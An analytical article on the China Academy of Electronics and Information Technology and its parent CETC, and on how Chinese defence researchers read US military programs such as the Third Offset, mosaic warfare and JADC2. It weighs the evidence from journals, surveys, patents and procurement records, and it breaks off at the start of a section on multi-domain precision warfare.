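# The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology and its reports on foreign military technology

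## The academy, its parent company and the US programs it follows

The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology (中国电子科学研究院, CAEIT) is a research institute in western Beijing that designs electronic systems for the Chinese military. It belongs to the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned company that makes much of China's military electronics. The academy also publishes a journal and reports on foreign military technology for Chinese readers, above all American plans to use networks, autonomous machines and artificial intelligence in war. Its texts give outsiders some idea of how people in China's defence industry see the competition with the United States. Their reliability as a guide depends partly on who wrote them, which is hard to establish.

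### CETC

The company dates from 1 March 2002, according to China Services Info's *China Electronic Technology Group Corporation (CETC)* (2019). Most of its research institutes are older. In *A Model Company* (2012), Luce traced many of them to the defence build-up of the late 1950s and 1960s, when they supplied electronics for China's first nuclear bomb, guided missile and satellite. In 2002 the state brought them together in one company. Luce counted 55 institutes, 184 commercial subsidiaries and 80,000 employees in 2012. The institutes had created most of the subsidiaries to bring their research to market.

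CETC has grown considerably since then, with revenue of 204 billion yuan (about $32 billion) in 2017. In June 2021 it took over Potevio, a state telecommunications firm, which brought its annual revenue above $50 billion. Grevatt's *China's CETC absorbs defence IT rival* reports that the merger was partly a defence against US sanctions. The US government had put several CETC institutes on its export blacklist in August 2018 and added four CETC subsidiaries in August 2020. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* shows that CETC is among the state firms that win the most AI contracts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party.

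CETC's institutes have widely different specialties and, in Luce's account, run more or less autonomously. Many also use second names. For example, the 15th Research Institute is also the North China Research Institute of Computing Technology, and the 29th has called itself Siwi Electronics. "A CETC researcher" in a Chinese defence text may therefore work on chips, satellite links or radar at any of several dozen institutes, and may never have had anything to do with the academy.

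### The academy

In a 2016 campus recruitment notice, *中国电子科技集团公司电子科学研究院2017年校园招聘简章*, the academy (电科院 for short in Chinese) called itself CETC's "overall" research institute, 总体研究院. In the Chinese defence industry, an institute of this kind designs a whole system and integrates parts that other institutes develop. The academy said its tasks were to research the development strategy of military electronics and to design, develop and integrate large information systems. It also builds electronics for use aboard aircraft.

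The notice gives no founding year, but in 2016 the academy said it was more than thirty years old, which puts its founding in the mid-1980s or earlier. The academy, which advises the state, had over a thousand staff, including three members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Wang Xiaomo, the best known of the three, led the development of China's early-warning aircraft, which carry a large radar and direct other aircraft. Wu Manqing, a radar engineer, was also an alternate member of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

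OpenSanctions' *China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology* shows the academy on a Canadian list of research organisations whose military or state-security ties could endanger Canada's national security. The academy's Chinese name appears in a longer and a shorter form, but the Beijing address in that entry matches the one in the recruitment notice, which helps confirm that both refer to the same organisation.

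In April 2026 a team under Li Fukai, a senior engineer at the academy and at a national laboratory for radio-wave propagation, published a paper in *Command Control and Simulation* on AI in electronic warfare, the contest to jam, intercept and protect signals. The team described AI systems that predict which frequencies will carry over long distances, and others that steer an antenna's beam away from interference. The Star's *'New form of war'* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post story, reports that error rates under heavy jamming fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. That result came from experiments at the National University of Defence Technology, a PLA university, so it is poor evidence of what the academy itself can build. Li's team also used the United States as a benchmark, writing that American early-warning aircraft, carriers and destroyers already carry devices that monitor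 radio conditions in real time.

The academy's journal is the *Journal of China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology* (中国电子科学研究院学报), which was in its sixteenth volume in 2021 and covers American forces as well as engineering. An article's appearance in the journal does not establish where its author works, so each article's affiliation line has to be checked.

### Who writes the foreign-technology reports

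Two answers are plausible: the academy's own staff, or a CETC strategy centre housed at the academy.

The academy lists strategy research first among its duties, which counts in its favour. Its researchers have also worked on tools for such research. *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023), a study of how the PLA uses open-source intelligence (information gathered from public material), describes a 2017 paper by academy researchers who thought there was too much online material to analyse manually. They proposed a web crawler to collect it, software to extract the key information and an algorithm to group the results into topics. One topic their method produced was the deployment of THAAD, an American missile-defence system, in South Korea. The paper is evidence of an interest in watching foreign militaries, but it does not identify an office that does so routinely.

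The hiring plan in the 电科院 notice also gives no clear evidence of a unit that studies foreign forces. Of 66 openings for new doctorates, 58 were for "system designers" and none was for an analyst of foreign forces. The closest match is a design post that gives preference to military enthusiasts who know foreign equipment. One year's vacancies are weak evidence, though, since an established unit may not have been hiring.

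In November 2015, CETC helped to found a separate centre for strategy research on electronic information engineering, together with the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the industry ministry and the state internet office. Ample Reads' *Chinese Academy of Engineering* describes this history but gives no link between the centre and CAEIT. This evidence does not settle the question of authorship. A report can safely be attributed to the academy if its authors list the academy as their employer or the academy issues it under its own name, but not if it only carries a CETC logo.

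### The Third Offset Strategy

The American programs that the academy follows grew out of one another, starting with the Third Offset. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technical advantage that makes up for an enemy's numbers. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to balance the larger Soviet army. After Vietnam it turned to airborne sensors and guided missiles that could work together against Soviet armour without nuclear escalation. In an interview for *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018), Dan Patt, a former deputy director of a technology office at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, called this second offset "very brittle". Engineers needed years to link one system to another.

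By the 2010s China and Russia had precision missiles and sensor networks of their own. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the search for a third offset in November 2014, and Deputy Secretary Robert Work became its chief advocate. Work wanted to rely on AI and autonomy. Machines would sift data faster than analysts could and help commanders choose among options, and crewed aircraft and vehicles would fight alongside uncrewed ones. He expected the lead to come more from putting such machines into the military's networks than from any single new weapon.

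The term "Third Offset" did not last. Work left office in July 2017, and the National Defense Strategy of January 2018 kept the focus on China and Russia without using the term. Some of the Pentagon's work from those years continued, including Project Maven, which began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video. A Chinese article from 2020 or later that presents the Third Offset as current American policy is therefore using an outdated name, though its substance is less outdated.

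### Mosaic warfare

Patt and Tom Burns, who directed DARPA's Strategic Technology Office until 2018, coined the term "mosaic warfare". In this approach, a commander assembles a force for each task from a stock of crewed and uncrewed systems, as an artist can make many pictures from one box of ceramic tiles. Burns compared existing weapons to jigsaw puzzle pieces, each "exquisitely engineered" for one place in one picture.

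In Magnuson's example from air combat, four American F-16s meet four enemy fighters. Under the mosaic concept, the Air Force also sends four fairly cheap drones ahead of the F-16s, each with a different sensor or weapon. The enemy pilots now face eight aircraft and have to work out what each can do. The American commander can accept losing the drones, and can replace them with others if the plan changes.

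Patt's larger proposal was to turn the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, into a kill web. In a traditional chain, one sensor reports to one command post, which directs one weapon, and the loss of any of them stops the attack. Patt proposed separating these functions so that any sensor could pass data to any command post and on to any weapon. With *s* sensors, *d* command posts and *a* weapons, there are *s* × *d* × *a* possible routes to a strike. Five sensors, four command posts and six weapons give 120 routes, and 96 remain if the enemy destroys one sensor.

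The arithmetic holds only if every piece can exchange data with every other, which was far from true in 2018. Burns conceded that the Army could not manage even a simple version, in which a ground robot spots a tank and passes its position to a launcher in the rear, because the interfaces did not exist. The F-35A and F-22, the Air Force's two most advanced fighters, reportedly could not share data without giving up their stealth. The arithmetic also counts the loss of sensors and launchers one at a time, but an enemy who jams the radio links they share can remove a great many routes at once.

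Mosaic warfare remained a concept, and the Pentagon never set out to buy a "mosaic force". DARPA worked on the parts in separate programs, including Gremlins, which aimed to launch groups of drones from aircraft flying beyond the reach of enemy defences. The argument for using large numbers of cheap systems later reappeared under other names, notably in Replicator, a 2023 Pentagon initiative to field thousands of expendable drones.

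### JADC2

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's attempt to fix the communications problem across all the armed services. A Navy ship could fire at a target using data from an Air Force sensor, and software would help match targets to weapons. JADC2 covers how the parts of a force exchange data and who gives the orders, while mosaic warfare is about what those parts are. The two are easy to confuse because they overlap in the kill web.

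Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) took shape around 2019. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a strategy for it in 2021, and an implementation plan followed in March 2022. The Army ran Project Convergence, the Navy Project Overmatch and the Air Force its Advanced Battle Management System, so JADC2 was never a single system, and the Pentagon had to make three networks work as one.

By 2023 officials were calling JADC2 "CJADC2", adding a C for "combined" to include allied forces. In February 2024 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that a first usable version was ready. But in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its CJADC2 investments or track progress. That August the Pentagon moved its chief AI office, which had run many of the CJADC2 experiments, under the official in charge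 of research and engineering. Of the three American efforts, CJADC2 has the best claim to be an active program, but Chinese analysts and other outsiders should not mistake the diagrams in its strategy documents for a working network.

### The Chinese frame

Chinese military writers place these programs in a three-stage history of war. Mechanized war depends on engines and firepower. Informatized war adds sensors, precision weapons and the networks that connect them, and the PLA drew its main lessons about it from the 1991 Gulf War. In intelligentized war (智能化战争), AI and autonomous systems take over part of the sensing, deciding and fighting. The stages overlap in practice. In October 2020 the Party leadership called for developing all three together, since the PLA had not completed the first two.

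Researchers at RAND (2026), an American policy institute, describe intelligentization as a top priority of Xi Jinping, tied to the aim of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. They examined more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025, along with statements by senior officers. Their sample covers the armed forces' own writing, and an engineer at a CETC institute may well use the word more loosely.

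The companion idea is system confrontation (体系对抗). In this view, modern war is a contest between whole networks of forces, and the side whose network keeps working wins, even if it loses more ships or aircraft. The natural targets are therefore command posts, data links and sensors. Jamestown's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* reports that the PLA's newspaper has restated this doctrine, describing contemporary war as systems warfare under informatized and intelligentized conditions. The same analysis found that the PLA's reforms of joint training were still incomplete, so the PLA itself has trouble getting its services to fight as one system.

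American network programs naturally interest readers trained in this theory, because a kill web is a network built to survive the attack that system confrontation recommends. Patt claimed that mosaic warfare descends directly from Sun Tzu. The three-stage scheme is Chinese, however, and the Pentagon presented JADC2 as a remedy for services that could not share data. A Chinese author who calls JADC2 a step towards intelligentized war is adding their own interpretation.

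## What the academy publishes and how it presents the United States

Few public texts about American military technology can be attributed to the academy with certainty. The most useful one covers DARPA's work on AI, and others cover early-warning aircraft and electronic warfare. The texts closest to the academy that discuss the Third Offset, mosaic warfare and JADC2 by name come from other parts of CETC or from the PLA.

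### Reports, a journal and public commentary

The academy's role in 世界军事电子年度发展报告, an annual report on world military electronics, is unconfirmed, as are the report's publisher, editors, years covered and chapter plan. A CETC strategy centre could equally have produced it. The report would be the obvious source for the academy's overall view of the United States, but it cannot be used as evidence of that view until its authorship is established.

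The academy publishes the *Journal of CAEIT*, so the journal's link to the academy is more certain. Some of its authors are from the armed forces. *The New Characteristics of AEW Aircraft Pattern Evolution in Recent Years* (Cao and Wang, 2024) lists two employers, the academy and PLA Unit 93209. Their order suggests that Cao Chen works at the academy and Wang Huaijun in the PLA unit. The journal's impact factor is 0.663, so its recent articles receive less than one citation a year on average. The journal of CETC's 28th Institute in Nanjing has a similar impact factor (0.707).

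Commentary for general readers appears in newspapers, where its connection to the academy is less clear. Global Times' *Future AWACS to include multiple platforms* includes remarks made at a 2021 seminar by two designers of China's early-warning aircraft: Lu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Cui Jixian, chief designer of the next generation of these aircraft. Both may well work at the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, whose engineer Wang Xiaomo led the development of such aircraft, but their titles don't confirm it.

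### Where the material comes from

An analyst in Beijing can do much of this work without secret sources. The Pentagon publishes its budgets and strategy documents, and DARPA has to describe its projects in public to attract bidders. Because there is so much material, academy researchers proposed in 2017 to collect it automatically. Their software's example topics included news events such as a confrontation between Chinese and Japanese aircraft over the East China Sea and an American air raid on a Syrian base. Grouping news stories can alert an analyst to something new, but it can't show whether a DARPA project works.

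The PLA was slow to automate. Haver describes a September 2020 tender in which a body under the Academy of Military Science, a PLA research institution, complained that its analysts browsed foreign websites by hand, copied out what they needed and translated it themselves. The tender asked for web crawlers, machine translation and data mining to replace this work, three years after researchers at the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology had published their proposal.

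That tender is one of 50 open-source intelligence projects that Haver found in procurement records from January 2019 to January 2023. The buyers included the Joint Staff Department, the army, the navy and the air force, and they wanted material on subjects ranging from the US Marine Corps' operating concepts to foreign research on AI. They bought from private companies, state firms and universities, so the academy is one of many possible suppliers. Haver's records end just as large language models were becoming good enough to translate, extract and sort text in one pass, so the software in those tenders is dated, though the sources have probably changed much less.

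The reports rely on public sources, including program documents that American officials write partly to win money from Congress. A Chinese analyst who takes these documents at face value will overrate the programs. Chinese authors are also far freer to discuss American equipment than their own, so academy engineers writing for open journals have good reason to give more detail about American systems than Chinese ones. Haver cites a 2020 warning by an official of the PLA's news centre that foreign agencies piece together military secrets from Chinese media, including photographs of equipment and speculation about the performance of weapons.

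### The Third Offset and DARPA's AI projects

The clearest CETC statement on the Third Offset is in a 2017 article on military AI by Wang Li, published in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of Chinese articles on the subject, opens with a passage from Wang's article and identifies Wang only as from CETC. Because CETC has dozens of institutes, the article can be attributed to CETC but not to the academy.

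Wang claims that AI weapons will "fundamentally change the way of warfare", to the point where machines kill people automatically. Wang writes that the leading military powers foresaw this and that the next arms race will be over intelligent systems. In this account, the United States planned its research early and announced the Third Offset to widen its lead over possible opponents. Wang warns that a country that falls behind will come under the control of others, so China "urgently needs to catch up" and should put great effort into research on military uses of AI.

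Wang attributes weakness only to China and treats American research plans as though they had nearly secured an American lead. That was a generous assessment of the Pentagon in 2017, months before it dropped the Third Offset's name. Wang's employer, CETC, also had something to gain, since it is among the main winners of the PLA's AI contracts. The alarm may still be sincere, but a defence contractor's employee's call for more military research is weak evidence of how large the gap was.

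*Analysis of Layout of U.S. Defense Preresearch in Field of Data Intelligence* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2020) is a better guide to the academy. Liu Lingqi and Qin Hao worked there, and their two co-authors came from Tsinghua University and the PLA's National Defence University. The article was funded by the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces. It is therefore about as close as an open publication gets to the academy advising the people who plan Chinese defence research.

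Liu and colleagues surveyed ten American defence research projects in "data intelligence", a field that takes in machine learning and the analysis of intelligence material. They sorted the projects into two groups, one on the foundations of machine intelligence and the other on its use by people working with machines. Across the ten they looked at four themes:

- enabling technologies
- reasoning from stored knowledge
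- algorithms that adapt to new conditions
- close partnership between humans and machines

The last of these was also central to the Third Offset, although Liu and colleagues organised their survey around projects rather than that policy.

They describe DARPA as a leader in AI and creative in developing it. Their summary mentions no American weakness. They say that data intelligence is changing both military theory and equipment, which brings China "opportunities and challenges". They advise China to remove the bottlenecks in basic research and aim to be among the leaders in theory, to develop the shared technologies under full Chinese control, and to design specific uses that would give the military new capabilities.

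The call for Chinese control departs furthest from the article's admiration of DARPA. The article appeared in December 2020, after the US government had put several CETC institutes and subsidiaries on its export blacklist. An engineer at a CETC institute could hardly recommend building on American chips and software, however good they were. Wang describes catching up as a race against a rival that is extending its lead, whereas Liu and colleagues give China a research agenda that would mostly make sense even if the United States made no further progress.

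### Mosaic warfare and JADC2

No text on mosaic warfare has a firm link to the academy or to any CETC author. The closest is *Thoughts on Software-Defined Kill Web Construction* (Lu 2024), which appeared in the journal of CETC's 28th Institute. Lu Huiming belongs to PLA Unit 31206 in Guangzhou, so CETC is connected to the paper only as its publisher.

Lu dates mosaic warfare to 2017 and writes that DARPA proposed it for "so-called" effective competition with near-equal rivals, but does not dispute the engineering. Lu reviews the difficulties of building a kill web and proposes a design based on AI and on software-defined equipment, whose functions engineers can change by rewriting code instead of replacing hardware. That would help with the missing interfaces that Burns admitted to in 2018, because engineers could reprogram a sensor's links to handle a new data format, while an older sensor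 would need new electronics. Lu is therefore trying to fix a known defect in an American concept rather than find a way to defeat it. In *Mosaic Warfare*, Dai (2024), writing from a Beijing laboratory outside CETC's listed institutes, also mentions technical and human obstacles but expects the research to keep driving the American military towards AI.

JADC2 gets similar treatment. In 2024 the 28th Institute's journal also carried *Development Trend of Joint All-Domain Command and Control in U.S. Space Force*, though publication there does not mean that a CETC author wrote it. The paper presents JADC2 as an answer to anti-access strategies, which use missiles, sensors and other weapons to keep an enemy out of a region. American planners mostly have China in mind when they use that term, so this is a Chinese account of a program aimed largely at China. It nevertheless reads like an engineering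 review, covering the obstacles posed by existing American command systems, the Space Force's planned command structure and the new technology that might support it. *Analysis of core abilities and supporting techniques* (Shan and Wu, 2025), from the National Defence University, still described JADC2 as a way to advance the Third Offset, seven years after the Pentagon had dropped the name.

The best source of advice from people who certainly work at CETC is a 2024 paper on a narrower subject, *美军软件现代化发展分析与启示*. In it, Zhang, Peng and Yin, of the 28th and 14th Institutes, examine how the American military buys and writes software. One of their cases is Kessel Run, a US Air Force unit that develops its own programs. Such "software factories" put programmers, security specialists and users in one team and release small updates continually, whereas a traditional contract might deliver one large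 product after several years. Zhang and colleagues recommend the American experience to "our military" as a reference for reform. JADC2 depends on software that can be updated in this way, because the services keep changing the systems it has to connect. An organisation that hoped to copy JADC2 would therefore also have to adopt some of these working habits, which is much harder than copying a diagram of the system.

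### Early-warning aircraft

Cao and Wang write about a type of aircraft that the academy knows from the inside. Height lets its radar see low-flying targets that a radar near sea level would miss, because the Earth curves away beneath the beam. With heights in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres at which a radar can detect a target is roughly

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *h*₁ is the height of the radar and *h*₂ that of the target. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can see an aircraft flying at 50 metres from about 48 kilometres away. From an aircraft at 9,000 metres the distance is about 420 kilometres.

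Cao and Wang begin with the early-warning aircraft's original purpose, which in 1945 was to fill a gap in low-altitude radar cover. Over nearly eighty years, the aircraft became an airborne command post that directs fighters and connects the steps of the kill chain. They expect this command role to become more prominent for crewed aircraft, whose main job will be to manage the air battle. Uncrewed early-warning aircraft are arriving faster than before, but Cao and Wang assign them detection rather than command, as an important supplement to crewed ones. They expect future aircraft to be agile, work together and act with some autonomy.

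This division of labour resembles the mosaic idea of separating sensors from command posts. A radar drone can fly further forward than a crewed aircraft because a commander can accept losing it. But Cao and Wang keep command in the crewed aircraft, and an enemy following the theory of system confrontation would attack a large aircraft that runs the air battle first. In 2025 the Pentagon proposed cancelling the E-7, its next crewed early-warning aircraft, partly because it was unsure that the E-7 would survive against a capable enemy, though many in Congress objected. Cao and Wang may still be right, since a drone has to send its data to somebody and enemy jamming can break the link. However, the academy has helped to design crewed early-warning aircraft and would presumably like to design more.

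The two designers in Global Times emphasized the network more. Lu said war is a contest of systems, not single aircraft, and wanted platforms in space, the air, on the ground, at sea and under water to work together. Cui expected the future early-warning aircraft to become an "information network system". These remarks fit the theory of system confrontation more closely than Cao and Wang's abstract does, possibly because big ideas are better received at a seminar than in a technical journal.

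Cao and Wang do not present any of this as a race with the United States. Their abstract treats the aircraft's history as shared by all air forces, although the aircraft of 1945 were American. The American influence is mainly in the vocabulary. Where the Chinese text has "kill chain", the English version has "OODA loop", an American fighter pilot's term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The English version also badly mistranslates 敏捷性 (agility) as "fragility", which would mislead anyone relying on it about what Chinese engineers expect of their future aircraft.

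### AI in electronic warfare

In their April 2026 paper, Li Fukai's team at the academy wrote much more directly about what China might achieve. According to The Star, they believe AI could help the PLA set up a radio link over 5,000 kilometres without a satellite. Shortwave radio can travel that far because the ionosphere, a layer of charged gas high in the atmosphere, bends it back to Earth. The usable frequencies change with the time of day and solar activity. If the frequency is too high, the signal escapes into space, and if it is too low, the atmosphere absorbs much of it. Software that predicts the right frequency hours ahead could keep a link open during a solar storm or after an enemy had destroyed the satellites.

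Another of the team's examples concerns the boundary between air and seawater, in which radio waves behave very differently. Researchers simulate this boundary with a physics-informed neural network, which they train both to fit measurements and to obey the equations for radio waves. The Star suggests that this could lead to communication between drones and submarines, although a more accurate simulation would not stop seawater from absorbing most radio signals within a short distance.

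The team's figures come from different settings. An AI system for steering antenna beams raised data rates by more than 25 per cent for 5G users at the edge of a cell, where the signal is weakest. In the jamming experiments at the National University of Defence Technology, throughput rose by nearly 300 per cent. The 5G result shows the method can help a phone network, where nobody is trying to defeat it. Neither result supports the team's larger vision of a network that learns from its surroundings and rearranges itself during a war.

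Li's team wrote that American warships and early-warning aircraft "routinely collect ionospheric data over key maritime regions", which the US military uses for navigation, communications and frequency allocation. A forecasting model is only as good as its data, and a better algorithm can't easily replace years of measurements over the Pacific. The passage is more modest than the headline about a "new form of war". The Star, not the academy, suggested in its own commentary that American electronic warfare had struggled against Iran and might do worse against China.

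### Threat, model or opportunity

Wang Li's article is the only one of these texts that presents the United States chiefly as a threat. Wang wrote that the Americans wanted to widen the gap and that China would suffer for it. The academy's authors are calmer and treat the United States mostly as a model, or at least as a standard of comparison. Liu and colleagues describe an American lead and list steps for China to take, while Li's team point to a specific American practice that China could usefully match. Zhang and colleagues, from CETC's other institutes, go furthest in recommending American methods.

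Liu and colleagues use "opportunities and challenges", a stock phrase in Chinese policy writing, to describe the technology, which any country can develop. They do not claim that the Americans have left an opening for China to exploit. Cao and Wang fit none of the three descriptions because they hardly discuss the competition.

The respectful tone of these articles is partly due to their form. A Chinese article on a foreign program often ends with its 启示, the lessons for China, so the writer has to find something worth learning. The word is in the titles of both Zhang's article and Dai's. Secrecy is another reason for the tone. If the academy's staff have studied how to jam JADC2's data links or shoot down American early-warning aircraft, they will not have put the results in a public journal. The open texts are good evidence that academy engineers take American research seriously and want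 China to match parts of it, but their lack of hostile language is very weak evidence of what the academy tells the PLA in private.

The contrast between Wang's alarm in 2017 and the ambitions of Li's team in 2026 does not show that the academy grew more confident, although China's military electronics did advance in those years. Wang was arguing for a research effort, while Li's team were describing the results of one, and Wang may never have worked at the academy. Showing a change of mind there would require the same kind of text from the same institute at both dates.

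## What outside studies, patents and contracts show

Many Chinese defence writers share the academy's respect for American research. Three surveys, together covering more than 200 Chinese articles on military AI, found that the writers generally thought the United States was ahead and wanted China to catch up. It is much harder to show that such writing affects what China builds. Patents and purchasing records are the best public evidence of what it builds, but they rarely show where an idea came from.

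### Surveys of articles up to 2022

The earliest survey is Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Fedasiuk examined 58 journal articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2016 and 2020. The writers tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of US investment. Fedasiuk compared their worries to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles.

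The reports often cited the gap with the United States as a reason for China to speed up its own research. Their writers may have exaggerated the American lead to win funding, but an honest analyst who believed the Pentagon's more optimistic program documents would have overestimated it too.

CSET returned to the subject four years later in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024). Bresnick read 130 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Most of the authors believed the United States was ahead. Two researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers. Bresnick thought this was perhaps an overstatement.

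Many of the complaints were mundane. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war in over four decades and so had little combat data for training AI, and that its exercises were too small and too easy to make up for the lack. They also worried about poor sensors, fragile data links and the difficulty of sharing data between the services, a problem JADC2 was supposed to solve for the Americans.

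Bresnick's method may make the PLA look somewhat weaker than its own experts believe it is. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career in China, Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness. If an author urged China to develop better sensors, for example, Bresnick inferred that the existing ones were inadequate. That inference is often fair, but an author may recommend better sensors simply because such articles customarily end with lessons for China.

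*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers a longer period, from 1988 to 2022. It draws on the 140 articles in CNKI, China's largest academic database, that have both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Ninety of them mention the United States, and together they name it more often than all other countries combined. The study, published in *International Affairs* in March 2025, concluded that Chinese authors used the United States as both a benchmark and a model to imitate.

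The oldest article in the collection, from 1988, already follows this pattern. In it, Qian Xiaojiang described American progress on AI systems for military decisions and told Chinese readers to "have some sense of urgency". Few others wrote on the subject until 2015, the year after the Pentagon announced the Third Offset. Interest grew in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. That year, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote that a country that fell behind in intelligentization might never recover, because it might not have time to do so in a war.

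Wang Li's alarm about the Third Offset, which also comes from this collection, was therefore fairly ordinary for its time. Few authors urged caution, though people who choose to write about intelligent warfare are likely to be enthusiasts. Two who did, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

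The surveys agree with one another, but they are not fully independent. Bresnick also used CNKI, and the periods overlap, so some of the same articles and authors probably appear in more than one of them. All three samples end by 2022, before large language models came into wide use. They are good evidence that Chinese experts felt behind in those years, but they are too old to show reliably how Chinese experts feel in 2026.

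### The academy's share

The academy contributed very little to these samples. Bresnick's list of the most common author affiliations includes four for CAEIT, compared with 14 for the National University of Defence Technology and five for a CETC laboratory that works on data links. The academy's four may all come from a single article, because Bresnick seems to have counted authors rather than articles. The five defence-industry institutes on the list have 23 affiliations between them, but defence-industry authors wrote only 16 of the 59 articles.

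The academy's journal published two of the 59 articles. In one, from October 2021, Xie Jing and Zhang Rui-jian survey American innovation in military networks and information technology. Bresnick cites their predictions that 5G will provide "seamless networking among unmanned systems" and that autonomous machines will leave far fewer people on the battlefield. The 5G prediction is optimistic, since an enemy can jam or bomb the base stations such a network depends on. It matches the admiring tone of the academy's own survey of DARPA, though Xie and Zhang's employer is unconfirmed.

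Search terms explain part of the low count. Bresnick looked for articles that paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". A CAEIT engineer writing about radar aircraft or command networks could easily use none of them. The 140-article study required two particular words in the title, which would exclude even more of the academy's work, and it does not sort its authors by institute. These surveys can't measure how much the academy wrote about the United States, though they can show that its attitude to the country was common.

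### Kill chains, webs and meshes

In a newer study much closer to the academy's field, Welch, Broyles and colleagues (2026) at the American research organisation CNA examined a large collection of Chinese writing on "kill processes", their term for kill chains, kill webs and kill meshes. A mesh contains so many sensors, weapons and other systems that an algorithm has to pick the route to a target. It can survive more damage than a web, but its behaviour is harder to predict.

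Much of the Chinese writing on the kill chain is fairly recent, and almost half of the articles acknowledge government or military funding. The writers openly treat the kill chain and its successors as American ideas. They follow mosaic warfare, JADC2 and a US Navy system that lets a ship fire at a target only an aircraft can see. They use American concepts both to justify their research and as a basis for engineering. They usually measure China's needs against what the United States has, and they imply that the PLA must be able to complete its kill chain before the Americans complete theirs.

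Some of the researchers work out rules for building kill webs or develop hardware and software to connect the parts. Others model the networks mathematically, devise measures of performance and run simulations. A simple calculation gives an idea of what such models do. Suppose that a strike takes four steps and that each step works 80 per cent of the time. The whole chain then works with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If a commander has *n* separate chains, the probability that at least one works is

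1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)ⁿ

which comes to about 79 per cent for three chains. The gain is large, but it depends on the chains failing independently. A simulation that ignores a satellite which all three share will make the web look much better than it is.

Welch and colleagues divide China's adoption of these ideas into three phases: thinking about the concepts, developing the technology and using it in operations. Most of their material belongs to the first phase. They found some development work, but no detailed account of the PLA using a kill web. The closest was a brief statement by China's defence ministry about improving kill chains in recent exercises.

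Academic journals publish concepts and models rather than accounts of secret deployments, so they would give this impression whether or not the PLA had a working kill web. Welch and colleagues note that the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military and statements by US Space Force leaders suggest more progress than Chinese publications reveal. Those officials have access to secret intelligence, but they also have an interest in protecting their budgets. Welch and colleagues still conclude that Chinese defence researchers' ambitions go well beyond anything the PLA has demonstrated.

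Discussion of mosaic warfare has spread beyond the technical journals. In September 2025 the PLA's newspaper printed an article by the military author Chai Shan on the future of air warfare, which lists mosaic warfare among new types of war. The Washington Times (2026) called the article "an internal Chinese military report", although it had appeared in a newspaper. A US Air Force think tank that translated it said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", meaning that it was close to an official view. A year before Chai's article, Dai still discussed mosaic warfare as an American research effort. Chai uses the term more broadly, which suggests that at least one PLA author now regards it as a general kind of warfare that other countries might adopt.

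### Patents and contracts

Patents are a step closer to building a system. Welch and colleagues found Chinese patents on hardware, software and cloud systems that could help connect a kill web. Within CETC, the 15th and 28th Institutes have done patent and prototype work of this general kind. This work fits their specialities, which are computing for the 15th and command systems for the 28th. But both institutes are distinct from the academy, and their work can't be credited to the academy's reports without a record connecting the two.

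A patent shows that somebody worked out a design in enough detail to claim it. The design may never have left the laboratory, and the PLA may not want it. The state also long rewarded Chinese institutes for the number of patents they filed, which gave them a reason to file ones of little practical value. But China keeps its most sensitive defence patents secret, so the public ones probably leave out some of the best work. A prototype is better evidence of serious intent, though a network that works on a test range may still fail when an enemy jams it.

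An earlier CSET study examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. CETC is among the leading suppliers, which gives the academy a chance to turn its findings into products and a commercial reason to conclude that China needs more such products.

Requests for proposals, in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids, show the PLA's plans at an earlier stage. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) refers to a newer study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, which covers thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests are more recent than any of the articles in the three surveys and come directly from the buyers. An officer who asks for a system has presumably found some money for it, so a request shows more serious intent than an essay about the future of war. But a request shows only what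 the PLA wanted. The bids may have been poor, or the system may have arrived late or not at all, and the most secret purchases would not appear in public records.

None of this proves that a report on an American program led to a purchase. A tender or planning document that named an academy report as its justification would be strong evidence. Without one, the influence could easily run the other way. The PLA may first decide that it wants a kill web and then pay institutes to study the American version. The large share of funded articles in the CNA study and the military funding behind the academy's survey of DARPA are compatible with either order of events. Welch and colleagues write only that research on kill processes "may inform" procurement and other decisions.

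### Multi-domain precision warfare and the charge of copying

Multi-domain precision warfare (多域精确战), which the PLA began to discuss in 2021, is the concept outsiders most often describe as a Chinese copy. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military, the PLA would use a network with AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American force, then strike them with precision weapons from whichever service was best placed.

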